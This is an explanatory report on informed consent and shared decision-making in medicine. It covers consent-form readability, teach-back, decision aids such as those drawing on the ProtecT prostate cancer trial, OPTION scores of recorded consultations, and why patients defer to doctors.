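Many consent forms are hard to read. The most common way to measure this is the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends on the length of sentences and words:

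Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Most people can easily read English text that scores above 60. A form that averages 25 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about 29. Rewriting it to average 12 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word raises the score to about 76.

*Readability of Informed Consent Forms for Medical and Surgical Clinical Procedures* (García-Álvarez and García-Sánchez, 2025) reviews 26 studies of 13,940 treatment forms and finds that about three-quarters of the results indicated poor readability. Forms for research have the same problem. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) describes them as long, legalistic and written at an 11th-grade level, roughly what an American 16-year-old can read.

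These formulas are crude. They rate "stoma" as an easier word than "afternoon", though far more people know the word "afternoon". Formulas designed for English also rated many Turkish forms as difficult that Turkish formulas rated as normal. And a clearer form won't help people who don't read it. *Informed Consent*, an article on the ethics of clinical research, summarises work by Agozzino and colleagues, who found that close to half of surgical patients had signed without reading the form closely.

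Tam and colleagues found that less educated participants were less likely to understand randomisation, placebos and their right to leave a trial. Weeks and colleagues found a clear link between education and incorrect answers about a cure only when they counted just the patients who thought a cure very likely. Patients who struggle with numbers presumably have particular trouble with risk, since they may not see how much worse a 10 percent chance is than a 1 percent chance. *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent* (2020), a review, found that only 4 of 52 studies examined whether the results varied with health literacy, the ability to find and use health information.

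Illness and fear probably reduce understanding further. Critically ill trial participants were less likely than others to understand what kind of study they had joined, understand its benefits or name a risk. But they often have to decide quickly too, so it is hard to separate the effects of illness and time pressure. Some people are also reluctant to admit that they don't understand. In the Canadian study, 10 percent said they had been afraid to ask questions.

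### Asking patients to explain it back

Clinicians can check whether a patient has understood a treatment by asking him to explain it in his own words, correcting what he gets wrong, and asking again. This method is called teach-back. For example, a urologist might ask a man what he thinks his life will be like after surgery. If he says that being fit will keep him from leaking urine, she has found a misunderstanding that she would have missed if she had relied on a signature or a nod, and she can explain that risk again.

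The 2020 review covered 60 attempts to improve on ordinary consent for medical and surgical procedures. It left out decision aids that help patients choose between treatments.

| Type of help | How many improved understanding |
|---|---|
| Written material | 6 of 14 |
| Videos, pictures, models or recordings | 15 of 27 |
| A combination of types | 2 of 3 |
| Interactive computer, tablet or phone programs | 11 of 13 |
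| Discussion with a test and feedback, or teach-back | 3 of 3 |

Interactive methods did best, probably because patients have to use the information and sometimes find out what they got wrong. Teach-back worked in all three attempts, but three is too few to be strong evidence. The table also shows how many attempts worked, not how much difference they made, and 44 percent of the studies had a high risk of bias.

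Simple written material can improve patients' understanding. In one trial in the review, Shukla and colleagues gave some cataract patients an information sheet that a seven-year-old could read. These patients averaged 10.8 out of 12 on a test, compared with 7.7 for patients who only had the usual conversation. Patients given a sheet written at a 13-year-old's reading level averaged 9.1, which was not a statistically significant improvement. More elaborate help doesn't always improve understanding either. Johnson and colleagues gave some knee replacement patients a video and a teaching session with a nurse. Right afterwards they averaged 11.1 out of 14, against 10.1 for patients who had neither, a difference that could have been due to chance. Six weeks after surgery, the two groups' scores were almost the same.

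Most of these studies tested too little of what patients need to understand. Of the 52 studies, 44 tested whether patients understood the risks, but only 18 covered the benefits and 16 the alternatives. Yet the patients who expected chemotherapy to cure them or a stent to prolong their lives were wrong about the benefits. Doctors could easily use teach-back to check this too. An oncologist could ask her patient what he hopes chemotherapy will do, and correct him if he says it will cure him. Weeks and colleagues warn that patients may like their doctors less for correcting them.

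## Do decision aids help patients decide for themselves?

Teach-back catches a patient's mistakes after he has made them, and only if the doctor asks about the right things. A decision aid, which is a leaflet, video or program, is meant to help earlier. It states the decision, sets out the options with their benefits and harms, and helps the patient work out what matters most to him. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a plain-language summary of more than 200 trials, describes them as an addition to talking with a clinician rather than a replacement for it.

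A decision aid for early prostate cancer might begin by telling the man that he has a choice. It then describes surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring in equal detail. It gives the results of each as counts, such as 5 men out of 100, because people can compare counts more easily than words like "rare" or "common". Finally, it asks him to weigh the results, a step called values clarification. He might rate from 0 to 10 how much he wants to avoid leaking urine, keep his erections or be rid of the cancer, and then see which treatment best fits his ratings.

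Patients usually get an aid before or after an appointment, or find it online. The Institute of Medicine paper also describes shorter tools for doctors and patients to use together during the appointment, such as option grids, which compare treatments side by side.

One reason to want a written aid is that doctors often leave out the drawbacks of what they recommend. In a 2007 survey of American adults that the same paper describes, patients said their clinicians discussed the reasons for a treatment or test more than 90 percent of the time. The share who reported hearing the reasons against it ranged from 20 percent for breast cancer screening to 80 percent for lower-back surgery.

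### What an aid could tell a man with prostate cancer

The best figures for this decision come from ProtecT, a British trial that randomly assigned 1,643 men with cancer confined to the prostate to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) gives the results after a median follow-up of 15 years. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues, 2023) covers the side effects the men reported between years 7 and 12.

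| Out of every 100 men assigned to each option | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Died of any cause | 23 | 21 | 21 |
| Had cancer that spread (metastases) | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Started long-term hormone treatment | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Wore pads for leaking urine, years 7 to 12 | 9–11 | 18–24 | 3–8 |
| Had erections firm enough for intercourse, year 7 | 30 | 18 | 27 |
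| Leaked stool at least once a week, year 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The small difference in deaths from prostate cancer could easily be due to chance, so the choice depends mostly on how a man feels about the other outcomes in the table.

Suppose one man has an active sex life and doesn't worry much between blood tests. He chooses monitoring because it gives him the best chance of keeping his erections for the next several years, and he accepts that his cancer is more likely to spread. Another man watched his father die of cancer that had reached the bones, and he expects to lie awake before every test. He chooses surgery because it cuts the chance of spread from 9 in 100 to 5 in 100, and he would rather wear pads than live with the fear. Both men understood the same table, and neither made a mistake.

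The advantage in erections doesn't last, though. By year 12, only 13 to 17 percent of the men in each group could have intercourse, partly because they had aged. A man of 52 might care much more about those extra years than a man of 69 would.

Many of the side effects in the monitoring column came from surgery or radiotherapy, which 61 of every 100 men assigned to monitoring had within 15 years. Among men who stayed on monitoring, 3 percent wore pads, compared with 16 percent of those who switched to treatment. That comparison isn't randomised, but it is consistent with the effects of surgery on the men assigned to it. A man who chooses monitoring may still have treatment later. Only about a quarter of the monitoring group were alive at the end of follow-up without having had any treatment for their cancer.

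Diagnosis has also changed since these men joined the trial between 1999 and 2009. Their doctors did not use modern MRI scans to find and classify tumours, and more than a third of the men turned out to have intermediate- or high-risk cancer. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, a review of low-risk prostate cancer, warns that the ProtecT figures don't transfer directly to men confirmed as low-risk by today's methods. Such men may well do better on monitoring than the table suggests. The side effects of treatment have changed less. Donovan and colleagues cite newer studies, with up to five years of follow-up, in which robot-assisted surgery affected urinary and sexual function much as the older operation had.

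A decision aid that shows outcomes per 100 men can't predict which outcome a particular man will have. Among 104 men whose cancer spread, about half had appeared to be at low risk when they were diagnosed.

### What trials of decision aids have found

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has been pooling trials of decision aids since 2003. Its latest update, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions and compared an aid with usual care.

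| Outcome | Effect of an aid | 95% confidence interval | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 | High |
| Values-congruent choice | 1.75 times as likely | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 | Moderate |
| Clinician controlled the decision | 0.72 times as likely | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 | High |
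| Regret | No clear difference | 3.1 points lower to 0.6 higher | 22 | High |

The ratios mean that if 20 of every 100 patients would normally leave the decision to their doctor, about 14 would do so after using an aid. If 30 of every 100 would normally have an accurate idea of the risks, about 58 would after using an aid, and 42 still wouldn't. The actual starting numbers vary from one decision to another.

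The gain in knowledge is well established but fairly modest. The review calls it large, but 11.9 points out of 100 is about one more correct answer on a ten-question test. "Usual care" ranged from general information about the condition to nothing at all, so an ordinary leaflet might produce some of the same gain, as the simple information sheet for cataract patients did.

The most important outcome for patient authority is values-congruent choice, which means a choice that matches what an informed patient says matters most to them. If 40 of every 100 patients would make such a choice without an aid, about 70 would with one. The reviewers had only moderate confidence in this figure because only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to it. The measure also combines being informed with choosing in line with one's values, so part of the improvement may just be a gain in knowledge.

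Patients who choose better don't regret their choices less, possibly because people can't regret missing an option they never heard about. Susan, the heart patient in the King's Fund report, regretted her mastectomy only after a friend told her about hormone therapy. A patient who gets an aid learns about the alternatives from the start, so she can regret passing them up if things go badly. The finding is still reassuring because it suggests that showing patients the harms and the alternatives doesn't leave them worse off afterwards.

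Doctors often worry that aids take too long. When patients used an aid before the visit, the length of the consultation didn't clearly change, although only five small trials measured this. When doctor and patient used one together, the visit took 1.5 minutes longer. That is little extra time for a decision about cancer surgery, but it is 15 percent of a ten-minute GP appointment.

The Cochrane reviewers call for more research on whether patients stick with the treatment they choose and on how aids affect costs. They also planned to examine preference-linked health outcomes, meaning whether patients end up with the results they cared about, but their main findings include none. For example, a man might choose monitoring because he wants to keep his erections, but these trials don't yet show whether using an aid helps men like him keep them for longer. The reviewers' search ended in March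 2022, so the review can't cover aids that people have since produced with large language models.

An average over 71 decisions can also hide aids that do little. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* pooled 19 trials of aids for men deciding whether to be screened. It found only low-quality evidence that the aids improved men's knowledge, and no statistically significant effect on whether men discussed screening with their doctors or were screened. The aids usually described the benefits and harms of screening but left out how accurate the tests were. Men need to know how often a test raises a false alarm to make this decision.

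For some common conditions, there are few studies of decision aids to pool. *Decision aids in patients with osteoporosis*, a recent review of aids for people with fragile bones, found 18 studies worldwide, only seven of them randomised trials. Osteoporosis suits a decision aid because patients have to weigh years of medication against a fracture that may never happen.

### Do aids change which treatments patients choose?

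Patients who use decision aids are on balance more likely to choose less invasive treatment, according to the Institute of Medicine paper. In 2009 Group Health, a health system in Washington State and Idaho, began giving patients with arthritis of the hip or knee a video and booklet about their options. David Arterburn and colleagues compared these patients with earlier ones. Group Health's *Introducing decision aids may lower surgery for arthritis* (2012) reports that over six months, knee replacements fell by 38 percent, hip replacements by 26 percent, and the cost of caring for the patients by 12 to 21 percent.

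These figures fit the Canadian finding that few medically suitable candidates for joint replacement wanted the operation. But Arterburn and colleagues did not assign patients at random. According to the Commonwealth Fund, an American foundation, they compared patients seen from January 2009 to mid-July 2010 with patients seen from January 2007 to July 2008. A financial crisis came between the two periods, and some people may have put off surgery because they couldn't afford time away from work.

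Fierce Healthcare, a trade publication, reports that providers used the aids with only 41 percent of eligible hip patients and 28 percent of eligible knee patients. The knee surgery rate fell by 38 percent. If the knee patients who got an aid had been no likelier than the others to have surgery, their refusals could have lowered the rate by at most 28 percent. Perhaps doctors gave the aids mainly to patients already likely to have surgery, or became more cautious about recommending it to anyone. Either way, the aids probably didn't cause the whole drop by changing patients' minds.

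A decision aid works well if the patients who want an operation after learning the facts get it and the others don't. This could make surgery more or less common. In the back pain study that Mulley and colleagues described, full information made some patients keener on surgery and others less keen. A fall in the number of operations therefore doesn't prove that decisions have improved, because it doesn't show whether the patients who had surgery wanted it once they knew the facts.

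### Who writes the aids?

Group Health both insured and treated its members, so it benefited financially when they had fewer operations. A company that sells surgical equipment would have the opposite interest. People should therefore ask who pays for an aid, though Group Health's interest doesn't mean its aids were slanted. The Institute of Medicine paper warns about developers who want to expand or reduce the use of a treatment, and about others who want to get a product on sale quickly. Some may rely on a few experts or an outdated guideline instead of reviewing the evidence.

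An aid, like a doctor's explanation, can mislead without containing a false statement. Hamdy and colleagues write that surgery and radiotherapy reduced the spread of cancer by half, and ProtecT supports this. An aid could print that claim in large type without mentioning that the number of men whose cancer spread fell from 9 in 100 to 5. Readers would then think surgery's advantages were much greater than the table shows.

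To guard against this, a group of researchers and others called the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration has published minimum standards. To count as a decision aid at all, a tool must:

- concern a specific decision
- help patients choose deliberately among options
- present the good and bad features of those options
- cover outcomes relevant to health
- avoid promoting compliance with a recommended option
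- help patients clarify their values

Under the Institute of Medicine paper's proposal, a tool that meets all six requirements would have to meet ten more to be certified. For example, it would have to describe benefits and harms in equal detail, using similar type and presenting statistics in similar ways, and show how uncertain its figures are. Assessors would then rate certified aids on another 28 points, including their evidence, their plain language and what they disclose.

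An aid can meet all six basic requirements even if its figures are wrong. Rating one aid on the IPDAS scale takes an assessor at least a day, and checking its figures against the underlying research is a separate job that takes longer. Certifying the organisations that produce aids would take less work, but an organisation with excellent written procedures can still publish a bad aid.

The requirements also leave the writer considerable control over which options to include, much like the control *McCulloch* gives British doctors in a consultation. A man whose urologist never mentions monitoring might learn about it from an aid written by someone else, but might not if his urologist's own hospital wrote the aid.

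American law has tried to encourage good aids in two ways. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 called for a national system to certify them, but Congress didn't fund it. Washington, the first state to act, passed a law under which courts presume that a patient gave informed consent if the doctor used a certified aid. A patient who sues can overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not." With no national system in place, the state proposed to certify aids itself.

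Legal protection gives busy doctors a strong reason to use an aid, but it rewards them even if the patient doesn't understand the aid. Some patients will skim a booklet just as they skim consent forms. In Washington, a patient who misread an aid would find it harder to win a lawsuit than one whose doctor had only talked to him, even if both had misunderstood the same risk. It would be fairer to protect doctors who also check that the patient understands the main facts, for example by teach-back.

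### Why most aids go unused

Even an aid that does well in a trial often goes unused afterwards. Stacey, Suwalska and colleagues (2019), in *Are Patient Decision Aids Used in Clinical Practice after Rigorous Evaluation?*, surveyed researchers who had tested aids in trials included in Cochrane reviews. Nearly all replied, and they reported some later use for 44 percent of the aids, but clinics had built only 28 percent into routine care. The researchers may have misremembered or not known about every clinic that used their aid.

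The obstacles researchers named most often were lack of funding, outdated aids, and clinicians who disagreed with using them. Some researchers had made no plan for after the trial. Keeping an aid current is expensive, particularly in fields such as cancer where treatments change quickly, and the Institute of Medicine paper notes that sales will stay low until more clinics adopt aids. Developers therefore have little money for updates, so their aids go out of date and clinics have another reason not to use them.

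An opinion piece on the BMJ's website argues that most clinicians and their organisations don't see decision aids as an essential part of care, and that expecting health professionals to hand them out may be wishful thinking when they have so many other priorities. Group Health shows that a determined organisation can do it. In its own account, published by the National Academy of Medicine (2013), Group Health reported giving out more than 31,000 aids in four years and reaching more than 65 percent of its patients having elective surgery. Most clinics are smaller and lack Group Health's financial reason to try.

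According to the Institute of Medicine paper, merely providing decision aids is not enough to change how patients and clinicians talk to each other. A man may arrive with his ratings filled in and a clear preference for monitoring, but his urologist may never ask to see the ratings.

Stacey, Suwalska and colleagues found that aids were more likely to stay in use if patients could get them online, if a government, charity or professional body endorsed them, and if they were designed to fit the way clinics already work. A patient can also use an online aid even if his doctor dislikes it. But he will look for one only if he knows there is a decision to make, and he usually learns that from his doctor.

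## How often are decisions shared in recorded consultations?

To find out whether doctors ask patients what they want, researchers record consultations and rate them. They most often use the OPTION (Observing Patient Involvement in Decision Making) score, which measures how far the clinician involves the patient on a scale from 0 to 100. Average scores in ordinary practice fall between about 16 and 32 and have hardly changed in twenty years.

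### How the OPTION score works

Elwyn, Edwards and colleagues (2005), in *OPTION Rater Manual*, describe the original version, which has 12 items. A five-item version followed in 2013. With either version, a rater gives the clinician 0 to 4 on each item and converts the total to a percentage of the maximum:

Score = 100 × total ÷ (4 × number of items)

Suppose a urologist sees the man with early prostate cancer, and a rater scores her on the five-item version.

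| What the rater looks for | What the urologist does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tells him there is a choice to make | Mentions in passing that there are other ways to treat this | 1 |
| Supports him in getting informed and thinking it over | Gives him a leaflet and says a nurse will phone to talk it through | 2 |
| Explains the options and checks that he understands | Says nothing about what any of the treatments involve | 0 |
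| Asks what he prefers | Asks, "You're happy with an operation?" | 1 |
| Takes his preference into account | Nods when he mentions leaking urine, then books the surgery | 1 |

She gets 5 points out of 20, so her score is 25.

In the 12-item manual, a score of 1 on an item means that the clinician made a minimal attempt at the behaviour it describes, and a 2 means that she reached a basic level of skill. A clinician who gets 1 on every item scores 25 overall, and one who gets 2 on every item scores 50.

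The 12-item rules are also fairly generous. If a patient brings several problems to one appointment, the rater scores the one on which the clinician involved the patient most.

### Scores in ordinary practice

Couët, Desroches and colleagues (2015), in *Assessments of the extent to which health-care providers involve patients*, reviewed 33 studies and found a mean score of 23 where there had been no effort to get clinicians to share decisions more. Ubbink, Shamoun and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent do general practitioners involve patients in decision-making?*, reviewed 29 studies of GPs and found a median score of 16. GPs without special training scored below 30 in all but one of the studies.

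The largest review, by Bresser and colleagues, covers almost 20,000 consultations in 174 studies, or 170 if the four studies that used both versions of the score are counted once. It is a chapter of Bresser's thesis on kidney cancer, and *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine* has accepted it.

| Review | Version | Ordinary practice | After training, a decision aid or similar help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couët and colleagues | 12-item | 23 | 34 |
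| Ubbink and colleagues (GPs only, medians) | Both | 16 | 28.5 |
| Bresser and colleagues | 12-item | 25.1 | 38.4 |
| Bresser and colleagues | 5-item | 31.8 | 47.7 |

The two averages for ordinary practice in the largest review are based on about 10,400 consultations, because the reviewers had to exclude studies with incomplete figures and patients whose clinicians had received help.

The difference between 23 and 31.8 in the table is not reliable evidence of a rise, because the five-item version tends to produce higher scores and the reviews have many studies in common. On the 12-item version, studies that appeared after the 2015 review averaged 25.9 and earlier ones 22.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among GPs, the average fell slightly, from 21.7 in studies published before 2012 to 18.7 in those published from 2013 on. Some GPs may still have improved. Meijers and colleagues,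 whose study is in the GP review, compared recordings from 2007 and 2015 and reported a significant rise.

### Doctors who believe they already share

*Do consultants do what they say they do?* (Driever, Stiggelbout and Brand, 2022) compared how 41 senior doctors at a Dutch teaching hospital said they usually make decisions with what they did in videoed consultations. In an earlier survey, 16 of the doctors had said they usually share decisions, 14 that they usually decide themselves, and 11 that they usually leave the decision to the patient. The researchers then recruited 781 of the doctors' patients and used the five-item version to score the main decision in each of 727 usable consultations.

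The mean score was 16.8. Doctors who said they shared decisions averaged 18.9, those who left decisions to patients averaged 15.6, and those who decided themselves averaged 15.0. These small differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for each doctor contributing many consultations. Scores also varied widely between patients of the same doctor.

The doctors did best at pointing out that there were options, but averaged only 5.1 out of 20 even for that. They averaged 3.3 for asking what patients preferred and 0.9 for helping them get informed and think the decision over. Bresser describes an observational study by other researchers in which clinicians failed, in 47 percent of consultations, to make patients aware that they had a choice.

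Driever and colleagues conclude that the doctors were "unconsciously incompetent" at sharing decisions. That is a little harsh on some of them, because the survey and the recordings measured different things. In the survey, doctors reported who usually makes the decision. Raters scored the recordings with OPTION, which doesn't evaluate who takes control, as Elwyn and colleagues state in their manual. A doctor who names two drugs and says "it's up to you" has left the decision to her patient but would get a very low score. The 11 doctors who said they let patients decide may therefore have described themselves accurately.

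The result is harder to excuse for the 16 doctors who said they shared decisions, since the score is meant to measure whether they did. All the doctors had volunteered and knew they were on camera, so if the recording affected them, it probably made them try harder than usual.

### Why doctors share so little

Doctors often blame a lack of time for not sharing decisions, and some evidence supports this. In the Dutch hospital study, each extra minute of consultation was associated with 0.73 more points, after allowing for the type of decision. Bresser and colleagues found a weaker link for the five-item version, at 0.45 points a minute. On the 12-item version, the link disappeared once they allowed for whether patients were seeing a specialist or a primary care clinician. Ubbink and colleagues found no link among GPs.

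Where longer appointments are linked to more sharing, the extra time may leave room to discuss options, or the discussion may make the appointment longer. The link is also too weak to explain much of the shortfall. At 0.73 points a minute, the Dutch doctors would have needed about 45 extra minutes to get from their average to a score of 50. The consultations used to calculate average scores in the largest review lasted 23 to 25 minutes on average, far longer than most GPs get, and the scores were still low.

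Sharing decisions does not seem to take much longer when doctors learn to do it. In six studies of GPs, the average consultation lasted 15.6 minutes before training or a new tool and 17.5 minutes after, a difference that was not statistically significant. Consultations may get longer while a doctor is learning, then shorten as the doctor improves. Bresser also suggests that some doctors who complain about time may really lack control over how they spend it.

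Skill matters more. When Ubbink and colleagues pooled seven studies of GPs, scores were 11.7 points higher after training or tools such as decision aids (95 percent confidence interval 7.5 to 16.0), a large gain for doctors who started near 20. However, GPs who had some training before they were recorded did not score significantly higher than the others, and no study followed doctors long enough to see whether the improvement lasted. Even with training or tools, average scores in all three reviews stayed below 50.

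Training also can't help doctors who don't think they need it. About 70 percent of clinicians consider shared decision-making important, and many believe they already do it. In 2021 the Netherlands launched a national campaign to encourage patients and clinicians to share decisions. According to Bresser, researchers found no difference from before it started. Doctors who think they already share decisions may well have assumed the campaign was for their colleagues. Driever and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly watch recordings of their own consultations, which seems more likely to change their minds than a campaign.

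Doctors don't seem to reserve shared decision-making for patients they expect to handle it well. *Patient Characteristics and the Extent to Which Clinicians Involve Patients*, an analysis of pooled data on 1,614 patients, found no significant link between OPTION scores and a patient's age, gender, education or general health. Consultations with white patients scored 33.2 and those with other patients 30.0, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Patients' reluctance to speak up may also lower scores, but a doctor can raise her score just by inviting them to speak.

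### Requiring doctors to share

Some governments and insurers now require shared decision-making, rather than just encouraging it. Medicare, the American federal insurance scheme for older people, made it a condition of paying for lung cancer screening. But a doctor can appear to meet this requirement by talking for a minute, recommending the scan and writing "options discussed" in her notes. An insurer that sees only the notes can't tell this from a real conversation. Washington State's law on certified decision aids has a similar weakness, since it protects doctors whose patients misread the aid.

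Blumenthal-Barby, Opel and colleagues (2019), in *Potential Unintended Consequences Of Recent Shared Decision Making Policy Initiatives*, warn that such policies could do harm if policymakers don't deal with the problems of defining and measuring shared decision-making. They want policymakers to state in advance the results they hope for, advise clinicians on which measurement tools to use, and review the effects regularly.

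An insurer could try to close the gap by requiring good OPTION scores. But it would have to pay someone to record and rate the consultations, and doctors might learn to recite the phrases that raters reward. The score would also need to be reliable enough to judge individual doctors, which is doubtful.

### Problems with the measure

Raters score only the clinician. Elwyn and colleagues chose this because clinicians have more power in the consultation, and patients are unlikely to take part unless the clinician gives them an opening. But a doctor may score badly even when his patient has read everything he can find, argues hard for monitoring, and plays a full part in the decision. The five-item version partly corrects this by crediting doctors who respond well when a patient brings up an option.

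Researchers also have not agreed on what score is good enough. Driever and colleagues compared their doctors with a proposed cut-off of 25, but Bresser and colleagues found only two studies that suggested any cut-off for the 12-item version. Nobody knows how large a difference must be for patients to notice it, so a rise from 25 to 38 after training could be a great improvement for them or a barely noticeable one.

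Results vary greatly between the studies behind these averages, and in the largest review chance accounts for less than 1 percent of that variation. Consultations about respiratory conditions had one of the lowest averages on the 12-item version, at 20.4, and the highest on the five-item version, at 65.6. Diagnostic decisions averaged 60.6 on the five-item version and treatment decisions averaged 33.0, but in the Dutch hospital diagnostic decisions scored lower than treatment decisions. These contrasts probably depend on which few studies fell into each group, so they are a poor guide to which specialists share decisions most.

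Some of the variation comes from how researchers use the scale. In *The current level of shared decision-making in anesthesiology*, the raters found the five-item manual too vague for their setting and wrote more specific definitions for each score. They then agreed closely with each other, but raters elsewhere did not have those definitions. Researchers also choose different decisions to score. *Shared Decision‐Making and Body Mass Index in Australian Antenatal Care* followed the 12-item manual and scored the discussion in which the clinician involved the woman most, while Driever and colleagues scored the decision most closely related to the patient's main complaint. *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Dutch Breast Cancer Surveillance Decision Aid* scored up to four decisions separately.

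*The quality of instruments to assess the process of shared decision making*, a 2026 review of 105 instruments, finds that none has sufficient evidence of quality. The 12-item OPTION scale may be the best of them, since the Australian study cites a 2020 review in which it had the strongest evidence of validity. The main finding doesn't depend on the scale being precise, because the average consultation would still score below 50 if the scale underrated every doctor by ten points.

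### Visits with little to share

A doctor can get a low score without having done anything wrong. Suppose a man chose monitoring two years ago, his latest blood test is stable, and he is happy to carry on. If his urologist just books the next test, a rater would give her close to zero. Doctors may also involve a patient over several appointments, and a rater who has only one recording will miss the rest. The 12-item manual assumes that the decision isn't urgent or life-threatening, so it would be unfair to apply it to a doctor treating a heart attack.

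Researchers could try to solve this by scoring only decisions in equipoise, where the evidence doesn't favour any one option. In *Saving Shared Decision-Making*, Opel, Gerstein and colleagues (2025) argue against this, because equipoise is neither necessary nor sufficient for a decision to need sharing. For example, a drug might clearly be the best way to prolong a patient's life, but he might prefer a shorter life without its side effects. And a surgeon might have no reason to ask her patient to choose between two equally good kinds of stitch. Opel and colleagues want researchers to focus less on when to share decisions and more on how to share them well in different settings.

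*Shared Decision-Making. A Primer for Clinicians* offers a simpler rule, that sharing is relevant whenever it is reasonable to offer alternatives. It accepts limits, particularly where a patient's preference conflicts with obligations to other people, as when someone declines a measles vaccine. The rule is more practical than looking for perfect balance, which is rare. But it leaves the doctor to judge which alternatives are reasonable, as British law does after *McCulloch*.

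The 12-item scale scores doctors partly on equipoise. On one item, a doctor earns marks for saying that there is more than one valid way to deal with the problem, and gets full marks only if she also explains why, for instance because experts are unsure which is best. A doctor who honestly tells her patient that one treatment is much better than the others would struggle to get full marks on this item, however carefully she asked what he wanted.

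Bresser and colleagues, who include Elwyn, defend the scale's basic requirements. They find it hard to imagine a consultation where inviting the patient's involvement, explaining things and asking for his views would be irrelevant, even if he wants the doctor to take the lead. The man with the stable blood test is a partial exception, though his urologist could at least have asked whether monitoring still suited him.

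Routine visits explain only part of the low scores. In the Dutch hospital, follow-up decisions scored about 10 points lower than treatment decisions, other things being equal, and diagnostic decisions about 6 points lower. Since the overall average was 16.8, treatment decisions can't have averaged much more than 27, or about 1 point out of 4 on each item. These were the decisions in which patients had the most to gain from being involved.

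## Why do patients defer to doctors, and do they lose authority when they do?

Some patients would rather leave the choice to the doctor, so a low OPTION score doesn't always mean that the doctor shut out a patient who wanted a say. Deference means following an expert's recommendation because the expert gave it, without assessing the reasons. The man with early prostate cancer might tell his urologist "You choose" because he trusts her and doesn't want the burden. He might dislike the idea of surgery but keep quiet because he is afraid of annoying her or because it has never occurred to him that patients can object. Or he might think the decision was his own when her description of the options largely determined it. He signs the consent form and has surgery in every case, so his signature doesn't show why he agreed.

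### What patients say they want

Most patients want to hear their options, but they differ on who should choose. In a 2002 survey of 2,765 American adults, 96 percent wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinions, yet 52 percent preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. *Patient Preferences for Medical Decision Making* (Arora and McHorney, 2000) analysed answers from 2,197 patients. According to *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries*, an article that defends delegation, 69 percent of those patients agreed that they would rather leave decisions about their care to their doctor.

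That statement doesn't mention sharing the decision, so a patient who wanted to talk everything through and then take the doctor's advice might well have agreed with it. In *Communicating With Physicians About Medical Decisions*, Adams, Elwyn and colleagues (2012) gave 1,340 patients the option of an equal role, and almost 70 percent chose it. Another 19 percent thought the doctor should be mostly responsible, and 11 percent thought they themselves should be.

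Many researchers use the Control Preferences Scale, which offers five roles. The patient decides alone at one end, the doctor decides alone at the other, and they share the decision in the middle. In the two remaining roles, either the patient or the doctor makes the final decision after seriously considering the other's opinion. Researchers often class patients as passive if they want the doctor to decide after hearing their views, although these patients still want a say.

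Chewning, Bylund and colleagues (2012) reviewed 115 studies in *Patient preferences for shared decisions*. In 63 percent of them, most patients preferred to share decisions, rising from 50 percent of studies before 2000 to 71 percent of later ones. Patients may have come to want more say, but the reviewers also found that answers depended on the questionnaire, so newer questionnaires could explain part of the rise.

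Preferences also vary with place and illness. In *Decision-Making Preferences among Advanced Cancer Patients in a Palliative Setting in Jordan*, 40.5 percent of patients preferred a passive role. In *Most cancer patients prefer shared decision making*, only 6 percent wanted the doctor to control the decision. One person may want different roles at different times. In a small study of heart attack patients by Decker and colleagues, described in Joseph-Williams (2016), patients wanted an active role when seeking emergency care, a passive one in hospital, and an active one again when planning their recovery.

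*Congruence between patients’ preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, found that on average 60 percent of patients had the role they wanted in decisions about their care, and that the others generally wanted more involvement. Patients asked after the decision were more likely to say they preferred a passive role. Some may have found it a relief to let the doctor decide. Others may have adjusted their wishes to fit what had already happened, so a patient who says afterwards that he was happy to defer may not have wanted to at the time.

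### Patients who keep quiet

Well-off and educated patients are also reluctant to challenge their doctors. Frosch, May and colleagues (2012), in *Authoritarian physicians and patients' fear of being labeled 'difficult'*, ran six focus groups with 48 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. About half had graduate degrees and 40 percent earned over $100,000, according to MedCity News' *Patients should risk the label of difficult to get the best care* (2012). The participants strongly wanted to share decisions, but they felt they had to defer during appointments and worried that doctors would label them "difficult". They knew they might need the same doctors again and felt dependent on their good will, according to the blog Health Populi.

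Adams and colleagues then tested this on a larger scale by asking 1,340 patients, all over 40, to imagine choosing a treatment for heart disease. About 93 percent said they would ask questions and 94 percent would discuss their preferences, but only 14 percent would voice disagreement if the doctor's recommendation conflicted with those preferences. Most (79 percent) felt confident that they could disagree, but only 14 percent thought it was socially acceptable and 15 percent thought it would do any good. Among those who wouldn't disagree, 47 percent feared seeming difficult, 40 percent thought it would damage the relationship, and 52 percent worried that it might stop them getting the care they wanted.

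The 14 percent figure probably understates how many patients would speak up. Adams and colleagues counted people as willing only if their answers averaged at least 5 on a seven-point scale, so some of the rest may have been undecided. The patients came from an online panel and were imagining an appointment, and they may behave differently with a real doctor. Still, age, race, education and income did not predict who would stay silent, which suggests that the reluctance found in the focus groups was not limited to wealthy Californians.

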